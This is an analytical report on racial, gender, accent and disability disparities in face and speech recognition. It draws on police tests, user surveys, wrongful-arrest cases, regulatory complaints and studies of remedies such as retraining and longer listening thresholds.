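The two studies' findings are more similar than their conclusions. In both, the software was best at identifying Black people or Black men. In the laboratory study, the rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, the lowest rate. With only 51 Black men and 86 white men, the test could easily have missed a real difference of eight percentage points. The gap was "not significant", meaning that chance could explain it, but there may still be a real difference.

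Street conditions may explain why the overall rates differed so much. The laboratory's results ranged from 84% at one place and date to 93% at another, slightly more than they varied between groups. Its recordings came from bright summer days, so a force would learn more about how its cameras perform outside a station in winter by testing them in those conditions.

Essex Police writes that neither study found evidence that the software falsely identifies people disproportionately. But in the Cambridge study, Black people were a quarter of the participants and four of the six who were falsely matched. The Cambridge researchers called this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If everyone had the same risk, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to measure the size of a bias, but the force should not have treated this result as reassuring.

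The laboratory's evidence on false alerts is also thin at a threshold of 55, because only three people set one off, even with a watch list of 180,000 faces. The laboratory divided the resulting rate by ten to estimate the rate for a more realistic list of 18,000, about one false alert for every 5,700 people who walked past. At 50, there were enough false alerts to reveal a significant difference between groups. With the list of 18,000, the rate for the worst-affected group was also above the limit of one in 1,000 in national police guidance, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting.

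### Whether being recognised more often is unfair

The main Cambridge finding concerned correct matches, while most complaints about face recognition concern wrong ones. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passed the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this needed further investigation.

Suppose 100 Black men and 100 white men, all wanted for the same offence, walk past a camera that performs as it did in the laboratory's test. It picks out 94 of the Black men and 86 of the white men, so it misses six Black men and 14 white men. People who think this is unfair argue that two men wanted for the same offence should run the same risk of arrest. If the software consistently finds one group more often, that group faces more enforcement even when every match is correct.

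Others answer that nobody has a right to be overlooked. Police are lawfully looking for all 200 men, and the camera made no mistake about the 94. By this argument, the fault is that it missed 14 white men, and the remedy is to find more of them. Essex Police takes a similar view, calling false identification the central national concern. The National Physical Laboratory also judges that false alerts generally matter more to the people affected than missed identifications do.

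The second argument is stronger about how serious the harm is, because an innocent person stopped in the street has a clearer grievance than a wanted person who is correctly identified. But the argument does not justify the difference between groups, which has nothing to do with what anyone has done. Wilding and Booth report that one possible cause is overtraining on Black faces, which would make the difference an accident of the developer's data.

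Which group is harmed also depends on who is on the watch list. Essex's lists include missing people and people at risk. If the camera is more likely to recognise a missing Black teenager than a missing white one, the white teenager is worse off. To find out which effect is larger, Essex Police would need demographic data about the people on its lists, but it does not routinely collect this because it chooses the names using crime data and intelligence.

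### Why Essex chose 55

The two kinds of fairness can require opposite changes to the threshold. The tests of the Police National Database showed that a high threshold can remove false alerts but leave a gap between groups in correct identifications. A very low threshold keeps that gap small, because the software finds nearly everyone on the list, but the extra false alerts may mostly affect some groups.

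Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, advised Essex Police not to set the threshold below 50 unless they had an exceptional operational need to find as many people as possible. He saw no case for going above 55, because the cameras would miss more offenders who threaten the public. A threshold of 51 was possible, but he thought it was not necessarily worthwhile, because it would raise correct identifications by only 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%.

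Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 can add more false alarms than correct identifications, even though it raises the correct identification rate by more, because almost everyone in a crowd is not wanted. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras, ten of them are on the watch list, and both increases are in percentage points. The lower threshold would find an extra 0.17 wanted people on average and produce about 23 more false alarms. A smaller watch list would produce fewer false alarms.

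The force chose a threshold of 55 and said it was confident it could resume deployments. The choice is reasonable, since both the laboratory's results and Taylor's advice support it. But it does not remove the difference that led to the pause, which appeared in the laboratory's results at 55, though it was not significant. Corsight, the developer, has a better chance of removing the difference by improving the software. Essex Police reports that its supplier has already reduced the disparity and is working on further improvements.

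### What police records leave out

Tests with volunteers can measure errors because the researchers know who everyone is. Police records mostly show what happened after a match that someone acted on, and they have no entry for a wanted person the camera missed. Essex Police reviewed its past deployments and found no sign of disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest, but because of these gaps the review could not detect a difference in who set off an alert.

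The same errors can also look common or rare, depending on what they are divided by. Bot Mutiny reports that a five-month police trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, led to 122 arrests and produced nine incorrect alerts. That is one error for about every 153,000 faces scanned, which measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which could be as high as 7% if the only correct alerts were those that ended in arrest. A civil liberties group disputed how the police calculated their error rate.

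Police also choose whom to scan, which neither figure measures. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone they have stopped and search for that face. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those selected in 2025 but about 7% of the population, so they were about four times as likely to be scanned as white people. Even if the software had the same error rate for every group, it would make about four times as many errors per head about people from ethnic minorities as about white people.

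The largest omission is people whom police wrongly question but never arrest. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database by November 2025, although journalists reported one a few months later. Nobody knows how many people officers visited or questioned because of a false match. Wilding and Boffey suggest that police could have misidentified thousands of suspects. This is possible, but they infer it from the number of searches, which exceeded half a million between 2018 and 2024. The true figure depends on how many false matches got past the human checks.

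CaraComp's account of the inspection notes that police do not always record a search, so in some cases nobody could trace a visit back to the software even if the person complained. Most people would have no reason to complain about face recognition, because they would not know that a search had brought the officer to their door. The connection is easier to see with live cameras. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says officers held him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved who he was. They did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include him. His case is public because he is suing the Metropolitan Police.

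## Surveys and interviews with the people misrecognised

People who use speech recognition usually notice the software's mistakes at once, unlike people whom the police question after a false match, so researchers can ask them how the mistakes harm them.

A word error rate does not measure the effort of repeating a request, speaking differently or finishing the task by hand, or whether users blame themselves or give up on the product. Speaking differently can even hide the problem, because if people put on a more standard accent for a voice assistant, the company's recordings of them will produce fewer errors than their ordinary speech would have.

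### Four American communities

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed speakers of under-represented varieties of English in four parts of the United States between 2023 and 2025. The study recruited 494 people and analysed the answers of the 215 who had the right background and had answered nearly every question. The Atlanta group was mostly Black, the Gulf Coast group included Black and French Creole speakers, the Miami Beach group was mostly Caribbean Hispanic or Black, and the Tucson group was mostly Native American. All of them used voice technology regularly.

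| Site | People | Felt their background was ignored | Repeated themselves | "I just stop using it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 44.2% | 87.2% | 47.7% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 36.1% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 62.8% | 83.7% | 55.8% |
| Tucson | 25 | 72.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| All | 215 | 53.5% | 82.8% | 49.8% |

There is no single figure for how many people adjusted their speech, because the Atlanta questionnaire offered different answer options from those at the other three sites. In Atlanta, 58.1% changed the way they spoke or code-switched (moved from one variety of a language to another). At the other three sites, 72.9% spoke louder, 71.3% slowed down, 66.7% enunciated more and 59.7% changed their words. Across all four sites, about a quarter imitated the assistant's way of speaking, and 21.9% got someone else to operate the device.

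Liang and Wassink treat "I just stop using it" as abandoning the technology, but many respondents may have meant only that they gave up on the request that failed. The question asked how they deal with a failure, and everyone who answered was still a regular user. The Tucson figures are also uncertain because each respondent there accounts for four percentage points.

### Who gets the blame

In open-ended answers, many participants said that the technology was not made for people like them, and some attributed this to narrow training data. One person on the Gulf Coast said that Siri called the wrong contact when asked to call friends with Black names. Another used a "white voice" with Siri to get a quick result.

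Some participants blamed themselves even though they knew the product was at fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described always wondering what they were doing wrong, and a participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Liang and Wassink do not report how many people felt this way.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users of Google's voice products record their experiences over two weeks. Twenty-eight (93%) had changed how they spoke to be understood, and 23 (77%) felt frustrated by errors. Most blamed the technology for the errors, and five (17%) blamed the way they had spoken. Of the 28 who answered a question about race, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology did not understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed.

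Neither study had a comparison group, and white users get annoyed with voice assistants too. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) therefore ran a controlled experiment, *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, with 54 Black and 54 white participants. Everyone gave the same requests to what they believed was a new voice assistant. A researcher was actually playing recorded replies, and each participant was randomly assigned a failure rate of 7.1% or 35.7%.

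When the assistant misunderstood them more often, Black participants were more self-conscious, were in a worse mood and had lower self-esteem. They also rated the assistant almost one standard deviation lower. White participants' self-esteem fell less, and they were otherwise largely unaffected. Both groups experienced the same errors, so the difference must come from what the errors meant to them. Wenzel and colleagues argue that being misunderstood reminds Black users of stereotypes about their speech, as it does in conversation with people.

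The experiment measured feelings only once, straight after the session, so it does not show whether any harm lasted. Its higher failure rate may also have been too high. The researchers based it on the 35% word error rate that Koenecke and colleagues found for Black speakers, but an assistant can often carry out a request despite mishearing some words.

### Women, people who stutter and second-language speakers

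Survey evidence about women is limited. Liang and Wassink's sample included 118 women, but neither they nor Mengesha and colleagues reported women's answers separately.

Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, asked 43 people to judge how voice AI systems replied to different speakers. Some participants heard their own requests converted into a man's or a woman's voice with another accent. One said the AI "responds better to male voices and takes the issue more seriously". However, the researchers had chosen the replies in advance and assigned them to voices at random, so this impression is not evidence that the systems favoured men. When the researchers tested three models directly, one gave slightly more relevant replies to male voices in five of six accents, while another did better with Eastern European women than with Eastern European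 men.

As part of Apple's work on recognising stuttered speech, Lea, Huang and colleagues surveyed 61 Americans who stutter for *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023). Almost all said close contacts usually or always understood them, but 54% of those familiar with voice assistants said the assistants understood them only sometimes or less. Asked what kept them from using assistants more, 61% said the assistant cut them off, 58% that it did not understand them well enough, 37% that they did not want others to hear them, and 22% that speaking took too much physical effort. One participant wrote that being cut off made them feel they had to rush, "which makes my speech worse". An assistant that stops listening after a short silence can therefore cause some of the stuttering it then fails to recognise.

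One participant interviewed for *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) asked a voice assistant to set a timer and got a web search until they switched from an Indian accent to an American one. Another, with an African accent, stopped using a voice assistant altogether. *StepWrite* (2025) reports that several non-native speakers testing dictation tools stopped using Microsoft Word's voice commands, even though they had a printed list of them. These accounts don't show how common such problems are.

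### Whether frustration follows measured error

Lea and colleagues also measured errors in recordings from 91 people who stutter, 53 of whom had taken the survey.

| Severity of stutter | Word error rate | Requests misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Moderate | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Severe | 49.2% | 18.4% |

The software got ten times as many words wrong for people with a severe stutter as for those with a mild one. Yet in the survey, there was no clear relationship between how severe people's stutters were and how often they used voice assistants or dictation. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and people may keep using a product that frustrates them. But a company that judged its service by usage could have missed the problem.

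Ratings can also differ before users know of any errors. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 people recorded requests in English, such as a description of symptoms, and software translated them into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about each translation. The English speakers rated the translation's usability from 1 to 5, first without being able to read it and then after learning which answers were right.

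| Speakers | First rating | Rating after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Native Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 |

The gap between white and Black Americans was 0.38 points before the feedback and 0.39 after, so learning about the errors hardly changed it. Black participants may have expected less because of past experience with speech technology, or the groups may use rating scales differently. The gap between white Americans and Hindi speakers grew from 0.30 to 0.52, probably because the Hindi speakers' translations were worse.

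Reported experience therefore matches measured error only loosely. Low ratings from one group are a good reason to measure its error rate, but not a substitute for measuring it. A small gap in error rates also doesn't prove that both groups have the same experience, since Wenzel and colleagues found different reactions to identical errors.

### Why the same error rate costs some people more

A voice assistant chooses from a limited set of likely commands, so it can often match a poor transcript to the right one. This is why participants with a severe stutter in Lea and colleagues' study had about half their words misrecognised but fewer than a fifth of their requests misunderstood. In dictation, however, every wrong word stays in the text until someone corrects it.

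Suppose two people both have a word error rate of 10%. One asks for a timer in six words and, if the request fails, spends five seconds repeating it. The other dictates a 300-word report for work and gets about 30 wrong words. At ten seconds each, correcting them takes five minutes, plus the time to find them. A participant in Mengesha and colleagues' study said she might as well have typed her message, but people who dictate because they cannot type do not have that option.

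The harm also depends on which words are wrong. Another participant in that study sent a message that came out as the opposite of what they meant, and the recipient lost a lot of time. Attanasio and colleagues found that the share of questions the Portuguese speaker answered correctly predicted usability ratings much better than standard measures of translation quality did. This may be partly because the English speakers had seen those answers before they gave their final rating.

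People can disagree about what counts as a transcription error. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. If someone says "I I I won" and the software writes "I won", the transcript suits a person sending a text message but not a therapist assessing the stutter, who needs the repetitions.

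### When the audience blames the speaker

At work, other people often see the errors. In *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, a doctoral dissertation at Cornell University, Kadoma (2026) tested how faulty subtitles affect an audience's opinion of the speaker. 207 Americans each watched two one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men. One clip had accurate subtitles, and the other had Google Meet subtitles with about three errors for every ten words.

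Viewers rated speakers about 0.45 points lower on a five-point scale when the software's subtitles contained mistakes, even though they could hear the talk. They judged the speakers less clear and less knowledgeable, and also rated the content lower.

The penalty was about the same whether the speaker's AI-generated voice had an Indian or an American accent. Kadoma argues that equal penalties still produce unequal harm, because speakers whose accents cause more errors are penalised more often. This argument is sound wherever error rates differ, but the experiment was a weak test of prejudice against accents, because the "American" voices did not sound very American to listeners. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant fully American, listeners rated them 27 on average, compared with 18 for the Indian voices.

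Kadoma's other experiments concern writing. People who judged press releases by fictitious freelancers were more likely to suspect some social groups than others of using AI. When they suspected AI use, they rated the work lower and were less likely to hire the freelancer, whatever the freelancer's group. In a third study, people who felt that an AI writing assistant suited them also felt more in control of the text, especially if they belonged to what Kadoma calls "minoritized genders". Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal either harm.

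### Who is missing from the surveys

Mengesha and colleagues accepted only people who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so it is unsurprising that 93% of them had changed their speech. The figure does not apply to African Americans in general. The researchers screened 1,865 people, asking about their race, how often errors occurred and why they thought they occurred. Comparing those answers by race could have shown how unusual the 30 participants were, but the researchers do not report doing so. Liang and Wassink also recruited from groups that earlier tests had shown to be badly served, partly through community centres and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with a complaint.

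Some studies also make the problem look smaller by excluding people who had given up on the product. Liang and Wassink, Mengesha and colleagues, and Wenzel and colleagues all required participants to be current users. Suppose 100 people try an assistant, it regularly fails 40 of them, and half of those 40 stop using it. A survey of the remaining 80 users would find that it regularly fails 20 of them, or 25% instead of 40%. Liang and Wassink cite a 2022 study in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much effort or worry said they would never return to them.

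These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so the percentages are best read as describing only the people who took part. To estimate how common these experiences are, a survey would need to draw a random sample from several groups, including white speakers of mainstream English, and ask former users why they stopped.

### Asking people to donate their voices

Developers need recordings from the people their products serve badly, and many of those people are willing to help. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% said yes to contributing "voice samples or feedback", 17.9% said maybe and 6.6% said no. But some may have had only feedback in mind, and the question did not mention payment or who would control the recordings. In Atlanta, 31% chose "maybe", the answer for people who wanted more information.

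Liang and Wassink object to treating this willingness as a free resource. People who already spend time repeating themselves would be doing more unpaid work to repair a product that a company sells. The errors had left one Atlanta participant "embarrassed, sad, and defeated". This participant was open to giving voice samples so that devices would work "for people like me", but expected to be paid. If people refuse to take part, however, the product may go on failing them.

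The terms Liang and Wassink propose are fair pay, a share in decisions about how companies build and use the systems, and accountability for the harm already done. Mengesha and colleagues add protection for contributors' privacy and anonymity. They also want developers to involve African American communities from the start and to ask speakers how they would like their dialect transcribed. Payment alone would not be enough, because a company could pay someone once for a recording and later use it for a purpose the person would have refused.

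People who stutter have contributed to research on stuttering technology mostly by supplying data. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with therapists. These partners helped prepare data in 24 papers but helped evaluate the results in only seven. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) gave people who stutter a larger role, as co-designers of the rules for labelling recordings of stuttered speech.

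## Individual cases, complaints and enforcement

Surveys are poorly suited to studying rare but serious injuries, which mostly become public through lawsuits, complaints and regulators. A case report can trace one error from the software to the person it harmed and identify who could have stopped it, but it cannot show how often such errors happen.

An individual case usually cannot show that a difference in error rates between groups caused the error. Suppose a system falsely matches Black women ten times as often as white men. If the rate for Black women fell to the rate for white men, nine in ten of the Black women's false matches would disappear. But nobody could tell whether a particular woman's false match was among those or would have happened anyway.

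### Robert Williams: a search without a threshold

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Five months later, city police sent stills from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, who searched about 49 million driving licence photos, mugshots and prison photos. According to *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024), an analysis for Williams's lawyers, the suspect's face was only about 43 pixels wide, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. The average distance between the eyes in the mugshots NIST uses for its tests is 113 pixels. A hat and shadows also hid much of the suspect's face.

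The state police ran two algorithms, each set to return 243 candidates. The police had either switched off the threshold or set it so low that the lists were always full, even when the suspect wasn't in the database.

Facial recognition software ranked Robert Williams, a Black father of two, ninth on one of two lists of possible matches. It had matched his expired licence photo, while his newer one appeared on neither list. A search of the FBI's database returned no matches. An analyst still chose Williams from the 486 pictures the software had returned, and a supervisor agreed within four minutes. Their report to Detroit police warned in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification.

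The poor image made a correct match unlikely, but the software was set to return a list of candidates anyway. As King put it, the software "did what it was configured to do". Detroit police then treated the lead as proof. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams, alleges that a detective showed six photos to a security consultant who had seen the thief only in the same video. Another detective had already told her about the face recognition match. The request for an arrest warrant mentioned neither fact.

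In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit later agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its policy.

### Porcha Woodruff: five approvals

After the Williams search, Detroit began to require a second analyst to check each match, but this did not protect Porcha Woodruff. In January 2023, a man told police that he had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know and that an associate of hers had then stolen his car at gunpoint. Police searched a mugshot database for a woman who had later returned his phone to a petrol station. The still they used showed her in a hat, looking to one side, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported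 Woodruff's lawsuit.

The search returned 73 candidates, and an analyst narrowed them down to Woodruff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Two colleagues confirmed her as a lead, and the victim picked her eight-year-old mugshot from a lineup. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the arrest warrant. None of these five approvals added evidence. The day before the lineup, a man police had caught driving the stolen car told them the woman was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad.

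The lineup depended on the search, so it was not independent confirmation. The software had selected Woodruff from millions of mugshots because she resembled the suspect, while a detective chose the other five photos by hand. If the culprit is absent and the witness picks one of six photos at random, an innocent suspect has a 17% chance of being picked. If the witness is three times as likely to pick the suspect's photo as each of the others, that chance is three in eight, or 38%.

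Officers arrested Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. The officer in charge of the case realised at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video, but said she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent about 11 hours in custody and then went to hospital with contractions. The court dismissed the charges in March.

In August 2025, a judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit, because she had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause or had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. The judge did not decide whether a face search can taint a lineup, since Woodruff had not adopted that argument. Her lawyer planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025).

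Under Detroit's settlement with Williams, which came after Woodruff's arrest, police can no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a lineup. Requiring other evidence is likely to prevent more errors than adding another reviewer, because a reviewer who sees the same two faces can make the same mistake.

### Christopher Gatlin: 17 months in jail

Two men assaulted a security guard on a train platform in St. Louis. Months later, a detective used facial recognition software to search local mugshots for a match to a blurred still of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask, according to a Washington Post account in the AI Incident Database. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent link to the scene. City policy called such results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to base any decision on them alone.

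The guard had suffered brain damage and could not identify his attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Police relied on AI recognition software in 8 criminal arrests*. The Kansas City Defender's sharply critical *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* reports that he had twice picked out other people and told officers he didn't want to jail the wrong person. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* reports that the lead detective later conceded in court that police had been wrong to steer the guard.

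Gatlin spent 17 months in jail according to the Federation of American Scientists, or 16 according to Techdirt, and took about two years to clear his name. Police conduct contributed more to the harm here than in Woodruff's case. A quality filter might have rejected the picture, but officers who steer a witness could also have jailed someone based on an anonymous tip.

### Later arrests and the role of race

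The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests involving facial recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Yu and Wessler's later list for the ACLU, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, has 14. Another man then came forward after two or three months in jail in Jacksonville, Florida. Wilkins, a technology reporter, writes that he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office there rejects "any assumption that the technology discriminates against any specific skin tones".

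These counts are minimums, since police often conceal their facial recognition searches. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, and the officer's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Reid received a $200,000 settlement. The total number of arrests that began with a search is also unknown, although New York police alone reported 2,878 in five years. Wrongful arrests could therefore be a tiny share of these arrests, or there could be many more than the known cases.

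Two white women each spent about six months in jail. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used face recognition to identify her as a woman who withdrew thousands of dollars with a fake military ID. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota, and her supporters say bank records place her in Tennessee. She lost her home because she could not pay her bills. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a face recognition policy.

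The other woman, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, faced charges over bank withdrawals in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. According to Yu and Wessler, the investigator told police in two of the three counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Both women spent much of their time in jail waiting to be transferred to another state. Lipps was in custody for more than three months before she reached North Dakota. Because of such delays, the length of a detention is a poor measure of how bad the software's error was.

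These cases show that white people are also at risk, but they do not refute the evidence of a racial gap. If Black people were ten times as likely to be falsely matched, and police searched equally often for Black and white suspects, one false match in 11 would still be of a white person. Black people make up a large share of the known cases, but this does not prove that the software is the cause. Police may search for Black suspects more often, and mugshot databases contain a disproportionate number of Black people. Higher false match rates for Black people probably contribute, but these cases are not enough to separate that effect from the others.

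### Rite Aid

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Rite Aid of failing to prevent harm from the face recognition it had used to look for shoplifters among its customers. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or considered whether errors might affect some customers more because of their race or gender.

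Where Rite Aid used face recognition also mattered. The FTC alleged that 80% of the company's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only 40% of the stores with face recognition were. If so, stores in other areas were about six times as likely to have the system, and customers there would have faced more false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. If stores with the system also had twice as many false matches each in those areas, the average number per store, including stores without the system, would have been about 12 times as high there.

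Rite Aid had also loaded tens of thousands of poor-quality pictures into the system, some from security cameras and social media, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. In one FTC example, the system reported the same person in stores from coast to coast more than 900 times in less than a week. Nobody could have made all those visits, so the company could have found this fault in its own records without any data on race. Employees acted on other false alerts, and in one incident they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

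Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the technology was a pilot in "a limited number of stores" that had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds. The company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition (Axios, *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, 2023). Because it settled, no court tested the evidence. The comparison between neighbourhoods cannot give an error rate for Black or Asian customers, since a shopper's race may differ from that of most people nearby.

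### A video interview at Intuit

In March 2025, the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which sells automated interviews. The complaint concerns D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit for several years and received good reviews and bonuses before she applied for promotion to seasonal manager.

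D.K. says that she asked Intuit for captions written by a person and that Intuit refused, telling her that HireVue's software had subtitles. She found none when the interview began and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). Intuit rejected her, and she then received feedback, which she believes software wrote, advising her to "practice active listening".

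If these allegations are true, speech recognition may have garbled both the questions in the browser's captions and her answers in HireVue's transcript. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by one of the groups behind the complaint, alleges that the transcription is inaccurate for deaf accents. Even if her transcript was inaccurate, the errors may not have affected the decision to deny her the promotion. Investigators could check this by correcting the transcript and having the same system assess it again.

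Both companies have denied the allegations. The federal agency handles such complaints in confidence, so the public may not learn what it concludes.

### Uber Eats and the missed match

The arrests and the Rite Aid alerts involved false matches, but people can also lose their income when a system fails to recognise them. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had to take selfies to verify his identity on the Uber Eats app. In 2021, the company removed him from the app because of "continued mismatches", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*.

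Because the app checks couriers repeatedly, small error rates add up. If the software fails to recognise one courier in 1% of checks and another in 2%, an app that suspends people after several failures could be much more likely to suspend the second.

Manjang brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. In British law, a rule that applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A shared match threshold could be such a rule. Uber Eats tried to have the case thrown out, but a judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*).

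Uber settled in 2024 for an undisclosed sum. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the company had by then reinstated Manjang, who was still working for it. Uber said that its checks help keep users safe and include "robust human review". The case was still at a preliminary stage when it was settled, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software failed Black couriers more often than white ones.

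## Trials of remedies: new data, new defaults and user controls

A settlement compensates people after an error. To prevent further errors, a developer can change the training data, change a default setting or let users choose for themselves. A few companies and researchers have published error rates from before and after such changes. Some gaps between groups shrank a great deal, though usually with some loss of speed or accuracy, or with extra effort.

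### New versions after a public test

Fifteen months after the "Gender Shades" test, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the same three products on the same portraits and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage-point gap in error rates between the groups each product served worst and best.

| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
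| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the original study released new versions within seven months of seeing their results. Each product's overall error rate fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, and none became less accurate for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM implied that more varied training photos had caused the improvement, but outsiders could not check this.

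Raji and Buolamwini credit the decision to name several competitors at once, because a company that did nothing would look bad beside its rivals. The poor results for Amazon and Kairos fit this explanation. But nobody had run this test on those two products in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test, because the original paper described its photo collection in enough detail for a company to rebuild it. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer who used every answer would have had an error rate closer to 17.0%.

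Collecting more varied data can harm the people in it. IBM built a collection of faces from photos that people had posted on Flickr under open licences. Those people had never agreed to help train face recognition.

The gains from new data look smaller for speech. *Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which adding stuttered speech to the training data reduced the word error rate on some voice commands by a relative 16%. Recognisers usually learn from thousands of hours of speech, far more than researchers can easily collect from people who stutter.

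General improvements to speech recognisers also help. Lea and colleagues ran recordings of 91 people who stutter through versions of Apple's recogniser released between 2017 and 2022. The word error rate fell from 29.5% to 19.9%. In the recordings with detailed labels, the newest version did better than the oldest on 44% of requests that contained a repeated part of a word, but worse on 12%. General retraining can also widen a gap between groups, as it did between Asian and Black speakers in Kolluri and colleagues' pruned models.

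### Waiting longer before the assistant replies

Apple's endpointing software repeatedly estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, based on the length of the silence and the words spoken so far. The assistant stops listening when the estimate passes a threshold. Apple's researchers started from a threshold that cut off 3% of requests from the general population. When Lea and colleagues tried that threshold on recordings of 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of their requests. Seven of the 41 had more than half of their requests cut off.

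The researchers then used recordings from another 50 people who stutter to choose three higher thresholds, one each for mild, moderate and severe stutters. They aimed for each threshold to cut off 3% of requests from people with that severity of stutter. The table shows how all four thresholds performed on the original 41 people.

| Threshold chosen for | Requests cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded in 5% of requests |
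|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds | 1.27 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds | 2.75 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds | 3.17 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds | 3.84 seconds |

The "mild" threshold provides most of the benefit. It adds 1.2 seconds to the typical wait and prevents about 19 cut-offs in every 100 requests. Moving from the "moderate" threshold to the "severe" one adds another 0.9 seconds and prevents fewer than two more.

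A rough calculation shows why one threshold cannot suit everyone. For these 41 people, an extra 1.22 seconds of delay lowers the chance of a cut-off by 18.9 percentage points. The change therefore saves them time if a cut-off wastes more than about 6.5 seconds (1.22 / 0.189), and repeating a request can easily take that long. For the general population, the default cuts off only 3% of requests. A threshold that prevented all of those cut-offs with the same added delay would save time only if each one wasted more than about 41 seconds (1.22 / 0.03).

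These figures come from recordings, so nobody has shown how people would react to the slower assistant. People who stutter might speak more easily once they no longer expected it to interrupt. But after three seconds of silence, some users might think the assistant had not heard them and start again.

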